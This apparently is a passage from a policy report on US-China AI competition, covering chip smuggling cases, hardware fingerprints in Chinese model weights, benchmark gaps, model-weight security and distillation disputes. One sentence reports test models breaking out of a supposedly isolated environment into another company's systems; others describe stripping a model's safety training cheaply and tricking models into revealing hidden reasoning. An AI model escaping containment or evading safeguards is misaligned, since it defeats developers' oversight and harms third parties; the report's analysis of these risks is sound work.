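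Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged diversion. American prosecutors have charged several employees of the American server manufacturer Supermicro with sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-equipped servers to a company that passed them on. They allege that the company bought far more servers than it could store or use, and that brokers moved most of them to China. The indictment states explicitly that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. The charges have not been proved.

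The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that built data centres across Southeast Asia and rented their capacity to Chinese technology companies. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The reporting suggests that the other 50,000 may have gone to China but does not prove it, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. A listing is an administrative decision, not a court's finding of guilt. A week later, Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

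If the allegations are true, the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases show a weakness in controls that rely on sellers to know their customers. Each first buyer could have passed an ordinary check as a real company outside China ordering servers for a data centre. CNAS has proposed that chips report their own location, which would reveal a missing shipment sooner than counting boxes would.

### Blackwell traces in Chinese models

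Physical evidence of where the chips went is scarce, but Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Will DePue, Unemployment Labs, 12 November 2026) uses those weights to work out what kind of chip a developer started with.

Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Their arrangement depends partly on the chip's number of processor cores. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of them. DePue recovered these traces and searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced them. The B200 and B300 have 148 cores and the related GB200 and GB300 have 152, which distinguishes both groups from Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100, H200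 and H800.

Six models matched Blackwell chips: DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Kimi K3.1-Pro may be a further-trained version of K3. Developers had disclosed the hardware for 24 of the models DePue tested, and the method identified it correctly every time. Sigma measures how far a match stands out from random variation. With so many combinations, chance alone might produce a match of about 8 sigma, but the best matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385.

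The result is strong evidence that these companies used Blackwell chips, but it does not show how they got them. The traces come from when a developer created the model, and DePue infers that the same kind of chip was used for training. The chips could have been in Malaysia, where renting them was generally legal, or smuggled into a Chinese data centre. For five of the six models, DePue also could not completely rule out specially configured AMD chips, though the United States restricts those too.

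DePue estimates that each training run needed between 500 and 3,000 Blackwell chips for about two to three months. The ranges around the estimates are wide, but even the smallest run would exceed the November threshold for renting from a single data centre. A developer that can gather 3,000 chips for three months can train a strong model even if it is short of chips for everything else, which may be why controls have trouble preventing any one model. RAND compares compute to factory capacity and argues that restrictions affect a whole industry more than a single product. The newest models that DePue could test from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and several others still matched the older Hopper chips.

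### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its Ascend 910C, which joins two processors in one package, has roughly three-quarters of the H100's peak speed. In September 2025 Huawei announced a successor, the Ascend 950, which can perform up to one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the peak of the H100, which came out in 2022. Huawei makes up for its slower chips by connecting large numbers of them, which uses more electricity.

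The Council on Foreign Relations tested whether Huawei could catch up with Nvidia by making more chips. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide about 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. This percentage would fall while Huawei's production rose fivefold, because Nvidia was making faster chips and more of them.

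*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, is more optimistic about Chinese production. It estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of them for Ascend processors, it could make tens of millions a year, though phones and other products also need that capacity. SemiAnalysis thought memory was the tighter limit, since Huawei was using up HBM bought before the ban and Chinese manufacturers were only beginning to make their own. The two forecasts are closer than they seem, because Huawei could become a large supplier to Chinese customers and still produce a small fraction of what Nvidia does.

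A Chinese EUV machine would change this. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a working prototype, though it had not yet produced usable chips. The government's target for usable chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. As with Soviet copies of IBM's computers, a prototype shows that the engineers understand the principle, but not that they can build machines that run reliably every day in a factory.

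### How large the gap is

Epoch AI's figures imply that at the end of 2025 the chips in China had computing power equivalent to a little under two million Nvidia H100s, counting legal imports, domestic chips and the median estimate for smuggled chips. OpenAI alone had nearly as much. The Chinese total excludes chips rented abroad, but it covers every company, university and government office in the country.

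In December 2026 Pilz and Khan projected that the top five AI developers in the United States would have ten times as much compute as the top five in China, with an 80 per cent interval from six to 18 times. About a third of the Chinese compute in their projection is rented abroad. If the new rule removed all of that and the Chinese developers did not replace it, the ratio would rise to about 15 to one. In practice they would replace some of it by smuggling more, buying from Huawei or renting from operators who ignore the rule.

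Rhodium Group, a research firm, instead measures the gap by comparing all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. It gives figures for two American policies.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent through American cloud providers | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
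| Enforce limits on renting and smuggling, and stop H200 sales | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Under either policy, the speed of Chinese chipmaking makes a large difference by 2030, and under strict enforcement it matters more than anything else. Rhodium expects the outcome to fall between the two policies, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. The strict policy would keep American developers well ahead for the next few years, but by 2030 its success would depend mainly on the equipment and memory controls.

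Export controls explain only part of the present gap. Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* points out that Chinese developers also have less money. Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on it in 2025 alone. Without controls, Chinese companies would buy more chips, but probably not as many as American companies do. The controls also raise the prices Chinese companies pay, since smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges.

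### Do the controls speed up China's own industry?

Huang has argued for years that refusing to sell to China helps Huawei. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia's chips have to write software for Huawei's, and the money they spend pays for Huawei's next design. If they could buy American chips, they would keep depending on American technology, and Washington could use that dependence as leverage. The controls have certainly cost Nvidia business. Huang said in October 2025 that its share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

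The Institute for Progress replies that selling chips to China would add to China's total supply and do little to slow its own chip industry. This is persuasive as long as chips are scarce. If Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can produce, Huawei sells everything it makes whether or not Nvidia sells there. Huawei would lose sales to Nvidia only once it could meet demand, and the limits of SMIC's technology and the shortage of memory have so far prevented that. Scarcity also affects the American side. CNAS (2026) argues that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies.

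Beijing's behaviour is the best evidence on whether sales would make China dependent on American chips. It restricted the H20 after Washington allowed its sale, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that it had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the American controls. Its leaders evidently want self-sufficiency whatever Washington does, and are willing to leave their developers short of compute for a while to get it. Selling them more chips is therefore unlikely to persuade them to give up that goal.

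But the controls probably strengthened this policy. Before 2022, Chinese companies had little commercial reason to choose a slower domestic chip with less mature software. Now they have to consider that Washington may cut off their supply at any time, as it did with the H20. Chinese manufacturers of chipmaking machines can also find customers who would once have bought American machines. Rhodium Group describes American hawks as giving up useful revenue and Beijing as giving up useful chips.

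Much of the dispute comes from treating the controls as one policy. Restrictions on finished chips give Huawei more customers, while restrictions on lithography machines and memory limit how many chips it can make. Someone who agrees with Huang about customers could still favour strict equipment controls, which cost Nvidia nothing. The argument against equipment controls is that they give Chinese toolmakers a protected market, and a successful Chinese EUV machine would permanently weaken the chokepoint. Until China has an EUV machine that works in a factory, the equipment controls seem to hold back its chip industry more than the loss of Nvidia's products helps it.

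## How far behind Chinese models are, and why

The leading American developers have roughly ten times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, yet Chinese models are only months behind on most tests. Estimates made in 2026 put the lag anywhere from about six weeks to nine months, and some analysts give a percentage instead. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests analysts choose and how they convert scores into time.

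### Turning scores into months

Since 2023, Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match American models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a low of four months and a high of 14. Epoch AI calculates the index by combining results from dozens of benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. It uses a statistical method from school testing, which assumes that every model has an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, and that a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it. Epoch AI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

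Small differences in score can change the estimated lag by months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3 passed it less than four months later with 145.3. OpenAI's o3 came out 16 days after Gemini and scored 147, which no Chinese model had matched by November. The scores are also uncertain. The interval around DeepSeek-V3.2's score is about six points wide, which equals about five months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the best models since late 2024.

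The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a similar statistical method, but fitted it to individual questions. Its nine benchmarks covered five subjects. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so DeepSeek had little chance to prepare for them. V4 Pro looked about equal to two-month-old American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but on CAISI's benchmarks it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

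| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

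The two models are close on tests that both have nearly mastered, and far apart on the rest. CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight, although abstract reasoning and hacking each had only one benchmark. DeepSeek did badly on both, so giving those subjects less weight would shorten the estimated lag. But CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked unflattering ones after seeing the results.

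Percentages tend to make the gap look smaller. According to Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7 per cent in March. The figure comes from a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Claude's rating was 1,503, about 40 points above Dola-Seed-2.0's. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a lead of that size means voters would prefer Claude's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The 2.7 per cent figure has little meaning because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing any votes. Voters also judge which answer they like, and they may like both answers to an easy question.

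Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, in the state-run China Daily (2026), gave a figure of about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. On any test with a maximum score, the percentage gap shrinks as the leader approaches the maximum. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores only six points below GPT-5.5 on the science questions in the table, but it gets two and a half times as many wrong.

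### Kimi K3 and the estimates since July

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 revived the argument in July 2026. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the list had no cybersecurity tests and hardly any difficult mathematics.

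scaling01 then measured the gap on two indexes. On the one published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, K3 matched American models from about six weeks earlier. On Epoch AI's index the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Artificial Analysis gives 58 per cent of the weight to short programming problems and to tasks that a model carries out as an agent, which developers can train for directly. K3 really is strong at some of this work. It was level with Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes chips run AI software faster, and ahead of it at designing web pages. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

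Hacking was one of Kimi K3's weaker areas. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing institutes tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which takes control of the target, while the best American models managed it on about 20 of the 41. The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the two strongest models finished six and seven times.

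These tests were preliminary. The institutes estimated K3's overall hacking ability from the browser tasks alone, so the estimate is very uncertain. The simulated network also had no defenders. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, took the results to show a lag of about six months. He put the general lag at six to eight months in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).

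Estimates from the autumn are no closer together. A Mozilla report in September put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, gives Fable 5 a score of 163 on Epoch AI's index and K3 158. At 14 points a year, that five-point gap is about four months. But when Epoch AI compared open and closed models since January 2026, it found that an eight-point gap amounted to only four months, because the frontier was moving faster. At that pace, five points is two and a half months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, as Washington tightened chip controls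 and American companies cracked down on distillation.

Most of these figures measure how long ago American models had the ability that Chinese models have now. scaling01 also estimated when Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview. If Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) kept improving at their recent rates, they would match it in late December 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April.

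Public tests also leave out models that developers have not released. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public could not use a comparable model until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. A comparison of release dates misses those three and a half months. Chinese developers must also have models in testing, but scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs for longer, and suspected in July that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back finished successors. OpenAI cancelled a release in September over safety concerns (Parrack 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*). The public gap is therefore probably smaller than the real one, and it can shrink because an American company has become more cautious about releasing models.

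### Why the lag is only months

Chinese developers get strong performance from relatively little training compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about a sixteenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. It scored 145 on the index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. xAI's Grok 4 may have used more than a hundred times as much compute as K2 Thinking and scored only two points higher. The compute figures for the American models are speculative and cover only the training of the finished model, not earlier experiments.

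Some of the savings come from versions of attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others, that need less computation. In the standard version, a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published methods that skip or simplify most of them. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, says in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that such methods cut the calculations about tenfold. Kyle Chan, testifying to the House committee on China in April 2026, described another saving, which is to store a model's weights in fewer bits. Moonshot built K2 Thinking to run with 4-bit weights, which take a quarter of the memory of the usual 16-bit ones, although some research finds that models get worse when their weights are stored in very few bits. Training a reasoning model involves generating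 huge amounts of text, so anything that makes the model cheaper to run also makes it cheaper to train.

Efficiency cannot fully explain how close Chinese models are to American ones, because American companies can read the same papers and apply the methods to far more chips. The newest Chinese flagship, Moonshot's K3, also isn't especially efficient. It has almost twice as many weights as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and McGuire notes that Moonshot charges more for it than Anthropic and OpenAI charge for some versions of their flagships.

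Followers also have an easier job than leaders. DeepSeek published its own reasoning model only about four months after OpenAI had shown that such models worked, and it did not have to test the ideas that OpenAI had tried and dropped. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including Meituan, a food-delivery company. The national lag depends on the best model among all of them, so one failed training run has little effect on it. If imitation matters this much, Chinese developers should find it easier to stay close than to take the lead. That fits the record, since every model to lead Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American.

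American officials prefer to explain the narrowing gap by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. One told Reuters that it was the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, and listed it alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

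Distillation clearly happened on a large scale, but it is less clear how much it helped. According to the three agencies, Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. But Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, so the data probably affected just the last stage of training. The agencies also say that DeepSeek used a dozen American models for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Most of these came out after R1's release in January 2025, and two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3. McGuire adds that K3 often identifies itself as Claude, which points to distillation, though K3 could also have learned this from the large amount of Claude's writing now on the web. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores cannot show how much of a Chinese model's ability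 comes from its developers' own engineering and how much from distillation.

If much of China's AI capability comes from the United States, its lag depends partly on how fast American companies move. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through means that include smuggled chips and distillation. They argue that the useful question is what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers would then quickly catch up to what they could copy, and further progress would depend on their own compute and research.

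American chips are part of the explanation too. The traces in K3's weights match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the White House has said that Moonshot trained it on banned chips in Thailand. Comparing American compute with the compute inside China therefore understates how much the best Chinese developers had. At least one model is a counterexample. Gul reports that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and that it reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But OpenRouter ranks models by how much people use them, and a cheap model can be popular without being near the frontier.

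Finally, benchmarks miss much of the benefit of having more compute. A benchmark measures how well a model does a task, usually with a fixed allowance of text. CAISI gave every model the same allowance to make the comparison fair, but this removes the advantage of a developer with enough compute to let its model work for longer. Scores also don't reflect how many copies of a model a country can run at once. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, and could run roughly nine times as many AI workers even if their models were equally good. Two countries with the same benchmark scores could therefore differ greatly in how much research or military work their models do.

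### The gap as evidence about the controls

The chip controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models, and critics often argue that the controls have failed because those models are only months behind. That lead is small by the standard that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set in September 2022, when he said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. But the controls were meant to limit China's total compute, and the gap there is wide. If Moonshot trained K3 on Blackwell chips and Claude's answers, K3 is also a poor example of success without American technology. It would show that the controls leaked, rather than that they restricted something unimportant.

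Supporters of the controls are also wrong to credit them with the whole American lead. By SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch AI's index, the gap was 26 points in September 2023, when Chinese companies still had chips from before the controls and could legally buy Nvidia's H800. It fell to about three points in January 2025, after Washington had tightened the rules, and grew to about nine by that November. The gap would not have moved this way if the controls were the main influence on it from year to year. They may have acted slowly, as old chips wore out and American companies bought newer ones, but a few strong releases on either side could produce the same ups and downs.

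Developers can also lag when no controls apply to them. Mistral, the leading French developer, can buy whatever chips it can afford. Its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139 that DeepSeek's R1 had reached four months earlier. Mistral had much less money than the American leaders, and so did most Chinese developers.

Chinese developers' own accounts are better evidence that the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek with profits from his hedge fund, said in a 2024 interview that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. A comparison of Chinese companies is weak evidence of the same effect. K3, which was trained on Blackwell chips, got further through the simulated network than Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which reached step 11. Zhipu's newest models with recoverable traces were trained on the older Hopper chips. But K3 was also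 newer, and the best-run company may also be the best at finding chips.

The two sides differ on where Chinese developers would be without the controls. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that the controls put China at a "large and growing deficit" in computing power, and that its developers smuggle chips, rent them abroad and distil American models to make up for it. On this view, companies that stay within months of the frontier despite the deficit would have caught up or gone ahead if they could have bought chips freely. Burke's account suggests the controls made less difference. He thinks Chinese developers found efficient methods because they were short of compute, while American ones at first just used more of it. With plenty of chips, Chinese companies might have found those methods later and ended up about where they are now.

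Burke is probably right that scarcity directed Chinese research towards efficiency, but it is hard to believe that scarcity helped overall. A company with more chips can still adopt efficient methods, and it can test many more ideas to find them. American developers are also short of compute by their own standards, so they too have strong reasons to save it. Chinese models would therefore probably be closer to the frontier today without the controls. They now lag by somewhere between two and nine months on public tests. Unless China would otherwise have taken the lead, the controls cannot have set it back by more than that, and less money and a later start must explain some of the lag. The controls have probably had a larger effect on how many copies of their models Chinese companies can run and how many experiments they can try.

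## Keeping finished models from being copied or used

A developer may need thousands of chips and several months to train a frontier model, but a single server can run it. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, which fits on a portable drive and could be sent over a one-gigabit connection in about three hours. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips have enough memory to hold the model, whereas DePue estimated that training each of the Chinese models with Blackwell traces took 500 to 3,000 chips. Whoever copies the file also benefits from every experiment the developer ran before the final training run, without paying for them.

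Outsiders can get a model's abilities by downloading published weights, stealing secret ones, or training their own model on the original's answers.

### Open release

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months on average. On its index, that lag corresponds to about the same difference in score as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, whose weights were released on 20 April, scored 151.6, which Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. American developers also publish weights, but seldom those of their best models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 141 in August 2025. Two days after releasing it, the company released GPT-5, which scored 150, and kept that model's weights secret.

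A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix it for every user at once, or switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, it can only delete its own copy and ask others to do the same. Users who have the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 without much harm to its other abilities. Kimi K3's safeguards may already be weak. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that they did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American government tests.

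Other developers also quickly build published models into their products. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Singapore's national model and K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates, both build on Alibaba's Qwen. CNAS notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Chinese open-weight models to their cloud customers.

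### Stolen weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, sets out five levels of security, each defined by the kind of attacker a developer at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
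| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The RAND team counted 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking, bribing staff, and breaking into buildings. It concluded that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take years and probably require help from government security agencies.

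In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security measures for its Claude Opus 4 model. It expected them to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and politically motivated hackers, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. That protection is close to level 3. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabit a second, copying out a file the size of Kimi K3 would take 130 days, which gives security staff a good chance of noticing.

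Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels as targets, from level 2 for some dangerous abilities up to level 4 for a model that could automate AI research. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved some of its technology to offline computers and begun blocking internet connections that nobody had specifically approved. None of these plans reached level 5.

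AI is also making attackers more capable for their size. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individual hackers who used Claude to attack many victims at once, which would have taken a skilled team a year earlier. RAND based its levels on the assumption that an attacker's strength depends on staff and money, so a developer that could stop a ten-person gang in 2024 may now face the same threat from one or two people. Developers can also misjudge their own defences. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an environment it believed was isolated and had reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody stole weights, but the higher security levels rely on this kind of isolation.

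The best-known leaks so far came from people who had permission to use the weights. Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week someone posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a version of an early Mistral model. A thief with better access could take a model the developer has not released at all, which a rival cannot download or distill.

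### How distillation works, and how much it transfers

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on answers from another, called the teacher. According to CNAS, the teacher can also write practice problems, remove errors from training data or grade the student's attempts. Grading is valuable for tasks such as rewriting a large program in another language, where a weak model cannot reliably tell whether the student succeeded. The most useful answers contain the teacher's step-by-step reasoning. American companies mostly hide this reasoning, so distillers try to trick the models into writing it out.

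DeepSeek published an unusually clean test of the method in its R1 paper, using its own model as the teacher. It trained a much smaller Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The Qwen model solved 73 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 80 per cent for R1. The same Qwen model solved only 47 per cent when DeepSeek instead had it learn by trial and error.

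An earlier experiment at Berkeley was less encouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' answers, but tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but little of its accuracy.

The two findings are compatible because worked solutions can teach a model to use knowledge it already has, but a chatbot's answers are a poor way to supply missing knowledge. Qwen had already learned a great deal of mathematics in its original training. Distillation should therefore help a company like Alibaba or DeepSeek, which can train a strong model on its own, much more than a newcomer that cannot.

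Nobody outside the Chinese companies can say how much they gained from distillation. CNAS says that measuring this properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Anthropic reports that in its own research, a model improved significantly with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It gives no figures for the improvement, and it has a stake in the answer. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the exchanges hardly touched on those subjects.

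### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, cited by CNAS, estimated that these exchanges came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Epoch AI had estimated that all the example answers used to train DeepSeek's R1 came to 6.4 billion tokens.

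Anthropic's September report accused seven Chinese developers and gave much larger counts for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

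The periods differ, so the totals are not directly comparable. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. It accused MiniMax of using a shell company to set up a resale service to collect such conversations.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One came from an engineer at a large Chinese state company and contained the company's internal code and login details, which reached an American company without the engineer's knowledge.

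The US government took up the complaint. In April a White House memo accused China of industrial-scale campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. In July the White House accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that day that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September OpenAI was making the accusation itself, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

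Much of the public evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused. These companies have published counts and descriptions, but not records that would let outsiders check who controlled the accounts. NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train K3, but Anthropic says only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes, by Zhipu, failed. Moonshot may have reached Fable through a cloud provider, where Anthropic sees much less of what customers do.

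None of the six companies the agencies named responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American developers also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted. Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" in Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

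The ministry also accused the Americans of a double standard, which is awkward for them because Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded their work from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). But the settlement does not answer the charge that Chinese companies got access with false identities and stolen payment cards, which would be fraud whatever they did with Claude's answers.

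### What countermeasures cost

Anthropic checks some users' identities, blocks requests that look like distillation, and shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. Stronger safeguards seem to have worked at least once, when Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up. It switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. One company's defences can therefore push distillers towards its competitors.

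Distillers can also replace banned accounts cheaply. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. One Chinese reseller lists the cost of bans among its ordinary business expenses, according to CNAS. American companies could catch more distillers by sharing what they see, but their lawyers worry about competition and privacy law, and Amazon promises cloud customers not to share their questions and answers with the model's developer.

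Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that abilities gained through distillation may not last as detection improves. So far, Anthropic's counts have risen from 16 million exchanges in February to about 190 million in September, though better detection would also raise them.

These measures also burden honest users. They can no longer see the model's full reasoning, which could help them spot a mistake, and some have to prove who they are. The three agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that if a company wrongly suspected a customer, that customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

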